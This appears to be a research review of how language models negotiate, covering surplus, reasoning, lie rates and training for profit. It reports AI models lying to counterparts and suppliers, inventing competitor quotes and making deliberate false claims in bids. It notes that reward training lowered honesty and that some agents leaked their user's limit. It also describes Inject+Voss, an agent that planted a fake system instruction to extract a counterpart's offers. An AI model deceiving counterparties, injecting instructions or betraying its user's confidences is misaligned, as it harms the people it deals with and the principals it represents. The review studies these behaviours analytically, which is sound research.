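The models that create the most surplus when negotiating with a copy of themselves do not always take the largest share from other models. The table compares the self-play totals with the rankings from cross-play, in which the models negotiated Hire Talent and IP License and, separately, the price of a contractor's job.

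| Model | Total surplus in self-play | Cross-play rank, several issues | Cross-play rank, price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 7 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 1 | 11 |
| o4-mini-high | 78.0% | 13 | 8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest totals in self-play but ranked first against other models when there were several issues. It ranked eleventh when only price was negotiated, where the gaps between models are also much larger. Leaving aside role and speaking order, the skill estimates imply that GPT-5 would get about 69% of the surplus against Claude Opus 4.5 in a price negotiation, while Claude would get 54% against GPT-5 in a multi-issue one.

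The ranking for several issues is less certain than it looks. The statistical model behind it lets actual shares vary around the expected share, with a variance of

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + κ),

where μ is the expected share and κ measures how tightly results cluster in a given scenario. For the price game, κ is about 12, so when two models are evenly matched, shares typically differ from 50% by about 14 points. For Hire Talent, κ is only 2.3, and the typical difference is about 28 points. One job offer therefore reveals little about which model is stronger, and the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 overlap. The statistical model is still an improvement on simpler ones. On games held back for testing, its squared error was about 14% lower than that of the best alternative, which estimated skill from wins and losses.

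The rankings also use the share, although a company choosing a model to negotiate its contracts would normally care more about the amount.

Reasoning doesn't explain who came out ahead here either. The model in first place was probably not reasoning, and the one in last place was reasoning at high effort. Better arithmetic didn't help a model take more, since among multi-issue deals that left both sides better off, a difference in accuracy had practically no relation to the share. (Most models also lied less often here than when haggling over a price.)

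Neither PieArena nor Hakimov and colleagues' study tests a multi-issue game in which only one side has reasoning. That comparison is needed to find out whether a reasoning model uses what it learns about its counterpart's priorities to increase the deal's total value or to take more of it.

### State tracking and planning

Zhu and colleagues ran a controlled test of something close to reasoning. They added two modules that make a model write private notes before each message. The state-tracking module records every offer, how far the counterpart has moved on each issue, and how much the counterpart seems to value each issue. The notes must distinguish priorities the counterpart stated from those the model inferred. The planning module then sets a goal for the round and drafts a package to offer. Its instructions are to give up issues that are worth little to the model and a lot to the counterpart.

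In self-play, the modules significantly raised the total surplus for six of the 13 models. Grok 3's rose from 85.4% to 96.2%, Claude Opus 4.5's from 80.0% to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75.4% to 86.0%. With the modules, no model did significantly worse than the student pairs. GPT-5 gained one point, which could be due to chance, and neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Grok 4 gained anything. These three had little room to improve, as did GPT-5.2 in the supply contracts described earlier.

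Three of 12 models improved significantly with the state-tracking module alone, and six did with both state tracking and planning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with state tracking alone, but its gain was smaller and no longer significant when planning was added. The models that gained most may already have been able to find good trades but didn't look for them unless prompted. Reasoning models may do some of this searching without a prompt. But the planning module also gives negotiating advice, including when to open with a bold offer and when to accept, so extra thinking alone may not explain the gains.

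When both sides had the modules in multi-issue cross-play, the weaker models caught up. ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh place and Grok 3 Mini from eleventh to eighth. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to fourth as its average share dropped from 59% to 51%. It did not necessarily bargain worse, because a model's share in cross-play also falls when its opponents improve. GPT-5's share rose from 56% to 60%, although with the modules it got slightly less than half against business students in Hire Talent.

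The extra notes also caused mistakes. In games with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy fell from 80% to 57%, and GPT-4.1 accepted deals worse than its outside option about 10% of the time, up from 3%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle with the added text when they already have a long scenario and scoring rules to follow. In the one-price bargaining described in the previous section, switching on a model's own reasoning made such mistakes less common.

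### Preparation, warmth and dominance in a large competition

The modules all came from one research team, whereas people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for their own negotiating agents in a competition held in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). The last two scenarios involved several issues.

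The competition's overall winner, an agent called NegoMate, had instructions to reason step by step before negotiating. It had to rank its goals, work out what each issue was worth, set a walk-away point, consider what the other side might want and compare strategies. It also had to hide this reasoning from its counterpart. NegoMate earned more points than any other agent in the multi-issue scenarios and was in the 99th percentile for value created. Its counterparts still gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings.

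NegoMate played nearly 400 negotiations, so luck is unlikely to explain its success. But its author combined step-by-step reasoning with a detailed checklist from negotiation textbooks and a rule of secrecy, and any of these could have made the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such strategies systematically. NegoMate also reasoned because its prompt told it to, which may work differently from a reasoning mode that a developer has trained.

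The evidence on negotiating style is broader because it draws on all the agents. Warm agents, which were friendly and showed an understanding of the other side's needs, did better on every main measure, including value created and value claimed. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. According to Walsh, warmth helped mainly by keeping the other side talking until there was a deal, while aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but reached deals less often.

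As in bargaining over a price, closing more deals can make up for taking a smaller share of each. When a negotiation over several issues fails, the two sides also lose what they could have gained by trading concessions.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents that fit this pattern. The Art of the Deal had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its counterparts walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to put building rapport first, then use what it had learned to claim as much value as it could. It did well at both creating and claiming value. An agent that writes warm messages therefore won't necessarily leave more for the other side.

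These are associations, since the participants chose how warm or dominant to make their agents. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

Inject+Voss, one of the most successful agents at claiming value, sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to best and final. It promised that the answer would stay hidden, then used it to reject anything worse. This is exploitation in the sense used here, because the agent gained by getting a counterpart to trust a false instruction. The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its place in the competition.

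Each pair of agents in the competition negotiated only once, so an agent with a bad reputation never had to face the same counterpart again. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it coldly.

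## Do reasoning models misstate the terms at which they would walk away?

Inject+Voss did well by getting its counterparts to reveal the last offer they would make. A buyer who knows the lowest price a seller would accept can offer exactly that and wait, so sellers have good reason to hide that price or exaggerate it. Reasoning could help a model do either by giving it time to work out what the other side believes and which claim would change its mind. Reasoning could also help a model notice that a claim is false and leave it out.

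### Silence, extreme offers and false claims

Suppose a seller would take as little as $100 for a used bicycle. She can keep a buyer from learning this in several ways. The last two columns show how we think the judges used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues would treat each one.

| What the seller does | Example | Honesty score, 0 to 4 | A lie in PieArena? |
|---|---|---|---|
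| Withholds her limit | "What would you pay?" | 2 | No |
| Opens with an extreme offer | "How about $220?" | 2 | No |
| Makes a misleading true statement | "The shop sells these for $250 new." | 1 | No |
| Makes a false claim about her limit | "I can't go below $180." | 0 | Yes |
| Invents an outside option | "Someone else has offered me $180." | 0 or 1 | Yes |

Buyers know that sellers come down, so a high opening price isn't a claim about the seller's limit. The statement about the shop price is true, but it suggests that the seller needs far more than $100. Only the last two examples are false.

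Some experimenters instruct the model never to reveal its limit in a message, as in the prompt for *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the benchmark with a scripted counterpart. A model that follows this instruction and tells no lies would score about 2 for honesty, so only scores below 2 are evidence of deception.

### The dispute over bluffing

People disagree about whether a false claim about one's limit is wrong. In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Albert Carr (1968) compared business to poker, where nobody blames a player for bluffing because everyone knows it is part of the game. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers forbid false statements of material fact, but according to an official comment, a claim about what a client would settle for ordinarily doesn't count as one. The rules would therefore probably allow a lawyer to say falsely that "my client won't take less than $180", but not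 to invent a rival offer.

Critics reply that many people never agreed to a negotiation in which bluffing is allowed. A buyer who believes a seller's false claim that "I can't go below $180" pays more as a result. Thomas Carson's *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993) argues that misstating one's position is often permissible when there is good reason to think the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong otherwise. On that view, it is often acceptable for two trading programs to bluff each other, but usually wrong for a program to bluff a trusting customer.

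An agent that bargains for someone else also has duties to that person. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) draws five from American agency law, including confidentiality, which forbids the agent to reveal its user's limit, and candor, which forbids it to make false factual claims on the user's behalf. An agent that follows both can stay silent about the limit and open with an extreme offer. Whether it can bluff about the limit depends on whether a stated limit is a factual claim, which is disputed.

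### Honesty scores in small price negotiations

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each of their five models bargain with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and bread. There were four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played every item eight times in each condition, for 320 negotiations per model.

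In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 judged honesty from the messages and the true limits, without seeing the private strategy notes each model wrote before its messages.

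In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.7 sold a loaf of bread to a copy of itself. The seller's limit was $1.32 and the buyer's was $2.64, and neither knew the other's. When the buyer offered $1.50, the seller replied that this barely covered the flour and the time, although the offer was 18 cents above its limit. The seller later claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and they traded at that price. The seller got 74% of the surplus and an honesty score of 0. The private note for the final message contains only a plan to signal that a deal was close, and nothing about the claim being false.

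The buyer had truthfully said early on that it could get a loaf at the market for under $2.65, which revealed its outside option almost to the cent. The seller then used this to present $2.30 as still below the market price. If the aim is to keep one's limit private without lying, the two copies of the same model made opposite mistakes in this negotiation.

The table gives the average honesty scores. When both sides knew both limits, there was nothing to hide, so the judge gave no score.

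| Model | Informed seller | Informed buyer | Seller, neither informed | Buyer, neither informed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (thinking off) | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (thinking off) | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning) | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.66 | 1.37 |

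All the average scores are below 2. An average close to 1 requires about as many 2s as 0s, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies, which score 0, were rare. If so, conversations that scored 2, in which an informed Claude buyer merely stayed silent, must have been about as rare, and nearly all of the informed Claude buyer's conversations must have included a misleading claim.

Both Claude models scored lower on honesty than all three reasoning models in every column. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if reasoning made models more deceptive, but it is weak evidence that reasoning makes them more honest. As before, the developer could explain the difference, and even the Claude models wrote out some strategy first. The difference is also small. When neither side was informed, each model scored 0.3 to 0.6 points lower as a seller than as a buyer, which is more than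 the gap between the most and least honest models' averages.

The choice of judge is another weakness, because GPT-5.2 scored itself and a newer model from its own developer. But Qwen3.5-9B scored as well as the two GPT models, which favoritism toward GPT models wouldn't explain. Zhu and colleagues checked for such bias in PieArena by comparing eight judges on the same transcripts. GPT judges found slightly more lies in GPT models' messages than the other judges' scores would predict, so any bias GPT-5.2 had here may have been against GPT models.

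### Why the uninformed side got more

In theory, a seller who knows that a buyer can pay at most $2.55 should ask for just under $2.55 and refuse to go lower. The buyer should accept, since a small gain is better than none. Yet the informed models made concessions towards their counterparts' extreme opening offers and ended up with the smaller share.

A simple rule shows how knowing more could hurt a negotiator. Suppose each side opens with the best price for itself that, as far as it knows, the other might accept, and the two then meet halfway. In this study, rice sellers had limits from $1.20 to $2.10, and buyers had limits from $2.10 to $3.00. A seller and a buyer in the middle of those ranges would have limits of $1.65 and $2.55.

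| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer opens at | Seller opens at | Halfway price | Seller's share under the rule | Seller's share in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.65 | $2.55 | $2.10 | 50% | 43–50% |
| Seller only | $1.20 | $2.55 | $1.88 | 25% | 28–42% |
| Buyer only | $1.65 | $3.00 | $2.33 | 75% | 62–68% |
| Neither | $1.20 | $3.00 | $2.10 | 50% | 46–60% |

The informed seller doesn't ask for $3.00, because she knows the buyer can't pay it. The uninformed buyer does offer $1.20, which lowers the halfway price. The rule overstates the effect but predicts its direction correctly in both one-sided conditions. It also fits the bread negotiation, where the opening offers were $1.50 and $3.20. Halfway between them is $2.35, five cents from the final price, so the false claim about the seller's limit may have had no further effect on the price.

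Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that misleading claims were not believable enough to move the price, while an extreme offer contains no claim to doubt. Yet the judge's scores for the uninformed side's credulity, also from 0 to 4, averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 when only one side was informed. A score of 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither side was informed, the averages were lower, between 1.44 and 2.05.

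This doesn't show that dishonesty is ineffective. The informed side was dishonest and did badly, but it might have done even worse if it had been honest, and nobody varied honesty while holding everything else fixed. Comparing the models' average gains doesn't help either, because each model played against itself.

### Lie rates in PieArena

In PieArena, models bargained with other models, and GPT-5 counted their lies by checking what they said against each side's private instructions, which it treated as the facts. It counted false claims about a party's own outside option or limits, but also invented facts and people, such as a boss who has refused a request, so the count covers more than misstated walk-away terms. It left out misleading true statements and vague remarks such as "the budget is tight".

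Zhu and colleagues calculate the lie rate by dividing the number of lies by the number of messages, and they report it as a percentage. One message can contain several lies, so the rate is not a share of messages, though one of their descriptions calls it that. Grok 4's rate of 11.3% means it told about 11 lies per 100 messages, while GPT-5.2 told about 34 and Gemini 3 Pro about 40. The table compares the rates in negotiations over several issues with those in haggling over a contractor's price. It covers the models whose reasoning status is reasonably clear, plus GPT-5.2, which can run with or without reasoning.

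| Model | Reasoning at default settings? | Lies per 100 messages, several issues | Lies per 100 messages, price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | Yes | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 6.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 47.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 19.6 | 28.9 |
| o4-mini-high | Yes | 6.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Unclear | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Grok 3 | No | 7.9 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probably not | 23.4 | 36.2 |
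| GPT-4.1 | No | 30.9 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably not | 23.3 | 50.4 |

In negotiations over price alone, four of the five reasoning models lied less often than any of the four models without reasoning. The exception, o4-mini-high, had the second-highest rate in the table. In negotiations over several issues there is no clear pattern, and the highest and lowest rates both belong to reasoning models. Developer also matters, since the two reasoning models that lied least on price both come from xAI. But xAI's non-reasoning Grok 3 lied three times as often on price as its reasoning model Grok 3 Mini. Those two models also differ in size, so the comparison is only weak evidence that reasoning reduces lying.

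Zhu and colleagues suggest that models lie more when price is the only issue because a seller who can't trade one issue for another has to argue from costs, urgency or other quotes, which the buyer can't check. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 3 Pro lied more when there were several issues, telling twice as many lies.

The closest thing to a controlled test is the use of two modules that made each model track the negotiation and plan privately before each message. In negotiations over price, the modules lowered the lie rate for nine of the 13 models. The rate fell from 46.8 to 20.6 for o4-mini-high and from 28.9 to 12.9 for GPT-5, but rose from 37.6 to 62.1 for GPT-4.1. In negotiations over several issues, GPT-5's rate rose from 19.6 to 28.9. More planning therefore didn't consistently increase or decrease lying. These changes could also be due to the planning module's negotiating advice or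 to opponents having the modules too.

The eight judges agreed only weakly on lies, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts came closest to those of two human readers on 96 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.76. The two readers' counts correlated with each other at 0.64. Differences of a few lies per 100 messages are therefore weak evidence, but those between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are large enough to remain even if the counts contain considerable error. Excluding each judge's scores for its own developer's models moved no model more than two places in the ranking.

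### How much lying gained

Zhu and colleagues also found that parties who lied more than their opponents took a larger share of the surplus, gaining 3.23 percentage points for each extra lie per message. At that rate, a party that sends six messages would have to tell six more lies than its opponent to gain about three points. A gap of 0.41 lies per message, like the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 in multi-issue negotiations, corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 points.

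The estimate comes from 3,270 multi-issue deals in which both sides did better than their outside options. It leaves out failed talks, so it would miss any deals lost because lying drove the other side away. It also compares negotiations in which no one was assigned to lie. A party set on bargaining hard may both lie more and ask for more, and the regression can't fully separate their effects, even though it controls for which models were playing.

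There is no such estimate for price alone, where lying was more common. The averages don't suggest that lying about price won models a larger share of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied most on price and took 41.7% of the surplus, one of the smallest shares. GPT-5 lied a little over half as often and took 63.1%. Grok 3 Mini lied least and took 45.2%.

These results conflict less with those of Miceli-Barone and colleagues than they seem to. The informed bargainers in that study misled their counterparts and did badly, but they also faced opponents who opened with more extreme offers, which is enough to explain their small shares. In PieArena, lying was associated with a slightly larger share in multi-issue deals. Stating a false limit could still gain a bargainer a point or two in either setting, but neither study gives good reason to expect much more.

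### False claims in bids for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) set out to compare the honesty of reasoning and non-reasoning models directly, but in competitive bidding rather than negotiation. In each of its 50 scenarios, two companies bid for a client's contract, and each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, which chose a winner from the bids alone, and an auditor, which checked the bids against the profiles and counted false claims.

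The reasoning models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The non-reasoning models were Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. After a first session, each model reflected on it, rewrote its own instructions and bid again. The table shows each group's average for the setting where each bidder made one proposal and the prompt didn't mention deception.

| Measure | Non-reasoning, first bids | Reasoning, first bids | Non-reasoning, after rewriting | Reasoning, after rewriting |
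|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 87% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| False claims per session | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Contracts won | 5% | 7% | 32% | 41% |

The two groups made false claims about equally often. When the prompt explicitly permitted deception, the rates were 93% and 94%. The study compared only six unrelated models, so it could have missed a modest effect of reasoning, but a large effect seems unlikely.

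Ying and colleagues found that reasoning models won more contracts on average than non-reasoning models, both before and after rewriting their instructions. They nevertheless conclude that reasoning models waste effort on elaborate lies and win less for it. Their main example is that, with permission to deceive, GPT-5 won 46% of contracts after rewriting its instructions and Qwen won 56%. But no other non-reasoning model did as well as Qwen. DeepSeek won 24% and Kimi 30%, while all three reasoning models won at least 42%.

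The low initial win rates seem to reflect the scenarios, which gave the tested model weaker abilities than its rival. A model in that position can't win by sticking to the facts, so the scenarios may produce more lying than an even contest would. When the researchers had the models reflect with honesty as a goal, Gemini won every contract, but the auditor still found more than five false claims per session.

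Most of these false claims seem to have been deliberate. In their written reflections, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, even without guidance to deceive. When asked afterwards whether they had been deceptive, the models recognized every case the auditor had flagged, except when the researchers had steered them towards deception.

If a company falsely claims that it can finish in four weeks when it needs ten, the client ends up with a late project, whereas a buyer who believes a false limit overpays but still gets the bicycle. Carr's comparison with poker does little to excuse the false bid, since clients don't expect bidders to invent their abilities. The study measures how willing models are to deceive under competition more than how willing they are to misstate their walk-away terms.

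### Invented quotes in simulated businesses

A model has more to lie about in a longer simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. Its score is the money it has at the end.

Inc., citing Andon Labs, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity. According to Claude World, an unofficial site, the model told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company, when it had also bought from competitors, and the supplier cut its price by 40%. According to the site, the model also cited competitors' chip prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation. Such invented prices misstate the model's outside option by implying that it could buy more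 cheaply elsewhere.

Later Claude models were inconsistent about deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deceptive behavior seen in earlier models, but much lower earnings. Claude Fable 5, tested soon afterwards, told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, which *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* lists as a lie. In tests from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

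Opus 4.8 may have earned less for reasons other than its honesty, so its result doesn't show that honesty costs money. When models competed against each other in Andon Labs' tests, GPT-5.5 quoted suppliers real prices and still made more money than Claude Opus 4.7, which invented quotes. This contrast fits the honesty scores above, where GPT-5.5 also did better than Opus 4.7, and makes a difference between developers a more likely explanation for those scores than whether the model was reasoning.

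These cases show that recent models will misstate their outside options without being told to lie. They don't show how often this happens, and none of the tests compares the same model with and without reasoning. The incentives were also strong. In the competitive version used for Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page summarizing the company's part in that model's safety report.

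### Agents that reveal their user's limit

A model can also fail its user by telling the truth. Liu tested 17 open-weight models on tasks such as refund disputes, medical bills and the sale of a bicycle. Each model acted for a simulated user, who gave it a limit, some private facts and rules about when to ask permission. The test covered 1,435 scenarios in which the counterparty might make a very low offer, falsely claim authority or use a pretext to seek private information.

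The models stated their user's limit in about a third of negotiations on average, with rates ranging from 2% to 80% across models. Liu counted the limit as stated only if the figure appeared in a sentence with words such as "the lowest we can accept", so an ordinary offer at the limit didn't count. Sixteen of the 17 models stated the limit more often than they agreed to a deal beyond it.

When the counterparty used a pretext to ask for an unneeded private fact, or asked for the limit outright, the models complied between 2% and 56% of the time. But they mostly volunteered their limits. Pretexts raised the rate of limit disclosure by only one percentage point compared with a cooperative counterparty in the same situation.

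Some models revealed their user's limit while trying to sound tough. In a dispute with an internet provider that had offered a $140 credit, Gemma 4 26B asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint if the two sides couldn't agree on at least $145. That was the user's limit, and the provider settled at exactly $145. Threatening to complain about anything below $160 might have won a larger credit, but it would have been a bluff. The model could have kept the limit private without bluffing by asking for $165 and not mentioning a lower figure.

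To measure how much disclosure worsens a model's deals, Liu added one sentence stating the user's limit to the model's first message. A deal at the limit scores 0, and the best deal an agent could get without breaking its duties scores 1. The added sentence lowered the score by 0.30 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence and in which the model hadn't already revealed the limit on its own.

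The design makes these losses large because Liu's counterparty is a program that, once it has learned the limit, offers exactly that and nothing better. The informed models in the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not do this. Revealing a limit to another language model may therefore cause smaller losses than Liu's figures suggest, at least until models learn to use the information.

An agent can do well by keeping its limit private, without bluffing. A simple program that never revealed the limit, shared useful evidence such as receipts, and asked for a supervisor when it got stuck scored 0.70 on average, while the best language model scored 0.32. Adding a checklist of the agent's duties to the prompt did not significantly change how often Qwen3.5-9B reached the right outcome without a breach.

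Reasoning might help a model keep its limit secret, since it could draft a message in private and remove the limit before sending it. Liu's results don't show whether this happens, because the models with a thinking mode ran with it off and the two gpt-oss models ran at low effort. Liu's framework can also be used to judge false claims to the counterparty, but the published results leave this out. Running the Qwen3.5 models with thinking on and off and counting both leaks and false claims would show whether reasoning makes an agent better at keeping its limit secret, more likely to lie about it, or both.

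## What happens when a model is trained to win negotiations?

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. A program can also check the final price in a negotiation, so researchers have used the same methods to train models to bargain for profit. The trained models mostly answered with little or no reasoning, so their results are better evidence about the effects of rewarding profit than about the effects of reasoning.

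### How the training works

Suppose a buyer can pay at most $50 and a seller can take no less than $30. The model plays the buyer in this scenario several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the negotiations turn out differently. A program then scores each one by the share of the surplus that the buyer won:

reward = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Failed talks score zero. For a seller, the top of the fraction is the price minus the seller's limit.

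Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of negotiations within a group. A negotiation's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in negotiations with a positive advantage and less likely to write what it wrote in those with a negative advantage. Here is an example with a group of four negotiations.

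| Outcome | Reward | Advantage | Rank | Advantage based on rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $34 | 0.80 | +1.40 | 4 | +1.34 |
| Deal at $40 | 0.50 | +0.41 | 3 | +0.45 |
| Deal at $46 | 0.20 | −0.58 | 2 | −0.45 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.24 | 1 | −1.34 |

The $46 deal earned the buyer $4, but the training still makes it less likely because the buyer did better in other attempts.

The same advantage applies to everything the buyer wrote in a negotiation. If it got the $34 price after falsely claiming that it couldn't pay more than $35, that claim becomes more likely too. Over many groups, a claim that makes no difference to the price should appear as often in bad negotiations as in good ones, so the effects should roughly cancel out, but a false claim that lowers the price will keep being reinforced.

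The last column replaces the rewards with their ranks, which keeps extreme results from distorting the training. If a garbled offer led the buyer to pay $500 instead of walking away, the reward would be −22.5. The other three negotiations would then have almost identical advantages, and the model would learn little about the difference between $34 and $46. The ranks would stay the same, so the last column would not change.

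### Higher profits and lower honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used ranks when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in batches of 64 scenarios, with 16 negotiations per scenario. They turned off its reasoning mode to save computing time, so any change came from the reward, not reasoning. They trained it separately as a buyer and as a seller, using both GRPO and CISPO, a variant that limits each update differently. The trained side was given both sides' limits, while its untrained counterpart was given only its own.

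| Trained side | Price change in its favor, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

Untrained models already scored below 2 on the 0-to-4 honesty scale when they knew more than the other side. When neither side knew the other's limit, the CISPO seller's honesty fell even further, by 0.85 points.

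The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the most the buyer could afford. The buyer's average gain fell from 63% of the surplus to just below zero, so buyers would have done better to refuse every deal. This happened partly because the buyer, an untrained copy of the same small model, accepted prices above its own limit. A stronger buyer would probably have refused deals more often.

Many of these buyers walked away. The share of talks that ended in a deal fell by 13 percentage points with the GRPO seller and by 28 with the CISPO seller. The CISPO seller hadn't practiced negotiating when neither side knew the other's limit, and training had made it too aggressive for that situation. It got higher prices there, but its average gain fell, so many more talks must have failed.

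Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved towards the seller in most conditions, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. When only the buyer knew both limits, the CISPO version achieved 83.1% of the available surplus, down from 90.0% before training. The losses reached 14% of the surplus in some pairings. Every scenario allowed a profitable deal, so each failure wasted money that the two sides could have shared.

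It is less clear that dishonesty produced the higher prices. In one negotiation over a bag of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17. Before training, the seller opened at $5.50 and the salt sold for $5.84. After joint training, the seller opened at $7.00 and the salt sold for $6.50, above the buyer's limit. Both opening messages talked blandly about a fair price, but the seller's honesty score fell from 2 to 0. The judge may have counted the high price itself as dishonest, or the seller may have lied in a later message.

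Another comparison suggests that a buyer can profit from training without losing as much honesty. When the researchers trained the CISPO buyer on the rewards themselves instead of their ranks, its honesty fell by 0.18 points, half as much as with ranks, and it still moved the price by 0.40 of the surplus. But the GRPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.30 points even without ranks.

### A buyer that learned to open low

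Liu and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself. The model has no long reasoning mode, but it wrote a short private thought before each message. They used the same reward they had used to score the untrained buyers, including the −1 penalty for exceeding the budget. Each training step included eight negotiations for each of 64 products.

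The buyer's tactics went through four stages:

- **Steps 0 to 12:** It stopped opening close to its budget and made much lower first offers.
- **Steps 12 to 20:** Its first offers became so low that sellers often refused to deal, and its average reward stopped rising.
- **Steps 20 to 30:** It opened slightly higher, and more talks succeeded.
- **Steps 30 to 60:** It lowered its first offers again, but this time about 90% of talks still ended in a deal.

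Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned how quickly to raise its offers, or how this seller responds to low ones. Replacing the buyer's messages with prices alone would show how much the words contribute.

In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget. The trained model offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said it could "go no higher", although its budget was $26 more than that. The seller accepted $30, leaving the buyer with 79% of the surplus. Liu and colleagues didn't measure honesty, so we can't tell how often the buyer made such false claims or whether training made them more common.

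The next table compares the trained buyer's average reward with that of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, the best untrained buyer. The last three sellers are the Qwen model instructed to act hostile or emotional.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, as in training | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.408 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3-30B, begging | 0.695 | 0.380 |
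| Qwen3-30B, insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-30B, unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 |

Both buyers closed about 92% of possible deals against the familiar seller, but the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in each deal, while GPT-5.4 took 44%. The trained buyer had an advantage because it had practiced against this seller.

The GPT-5.4 seller is a better test of whether the trained buyer's skill carries over. Against it, the trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer, but closed only 75% of possible deals, compared with the GPT-5.4 buyer's 91%. The published shares against this seller seem to count failed talks as zero, unlike those against the familiar seller. If so, the trained buyer got about 54% of each completed deal and the GPT-5.4 buyer about 20%. The trained buyer's tactics raised its own profit but reduced the two sides' combined gain.

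Liu and colleagues suggest that general reasoning models do poorly against the begging seller because they show it too much sympathy. GPT-5.4's results don't support this, since its reward was almost as high against the begging seller as against the ordinary one.

### A seller that learned to hold out

In their study of a seller facing three buyers, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to sell to the trained buyer. They based its reward on how far the price rose from the seller's cost towards the list price. The seller first learned not to offer prices below its cost, a mistake that had ended about a quarter of its early negotiations. It then learned to close more deals, though still at low prices. Its prices didn't rise much until after about 30 of the 72 training steps.

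The trained seller earned an average reward of 0.580, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning. It closed 83% of its negotiations, compared with 68% for GPT-5.1, and captured 70% of the gap between cost and list price, compared with 18%.

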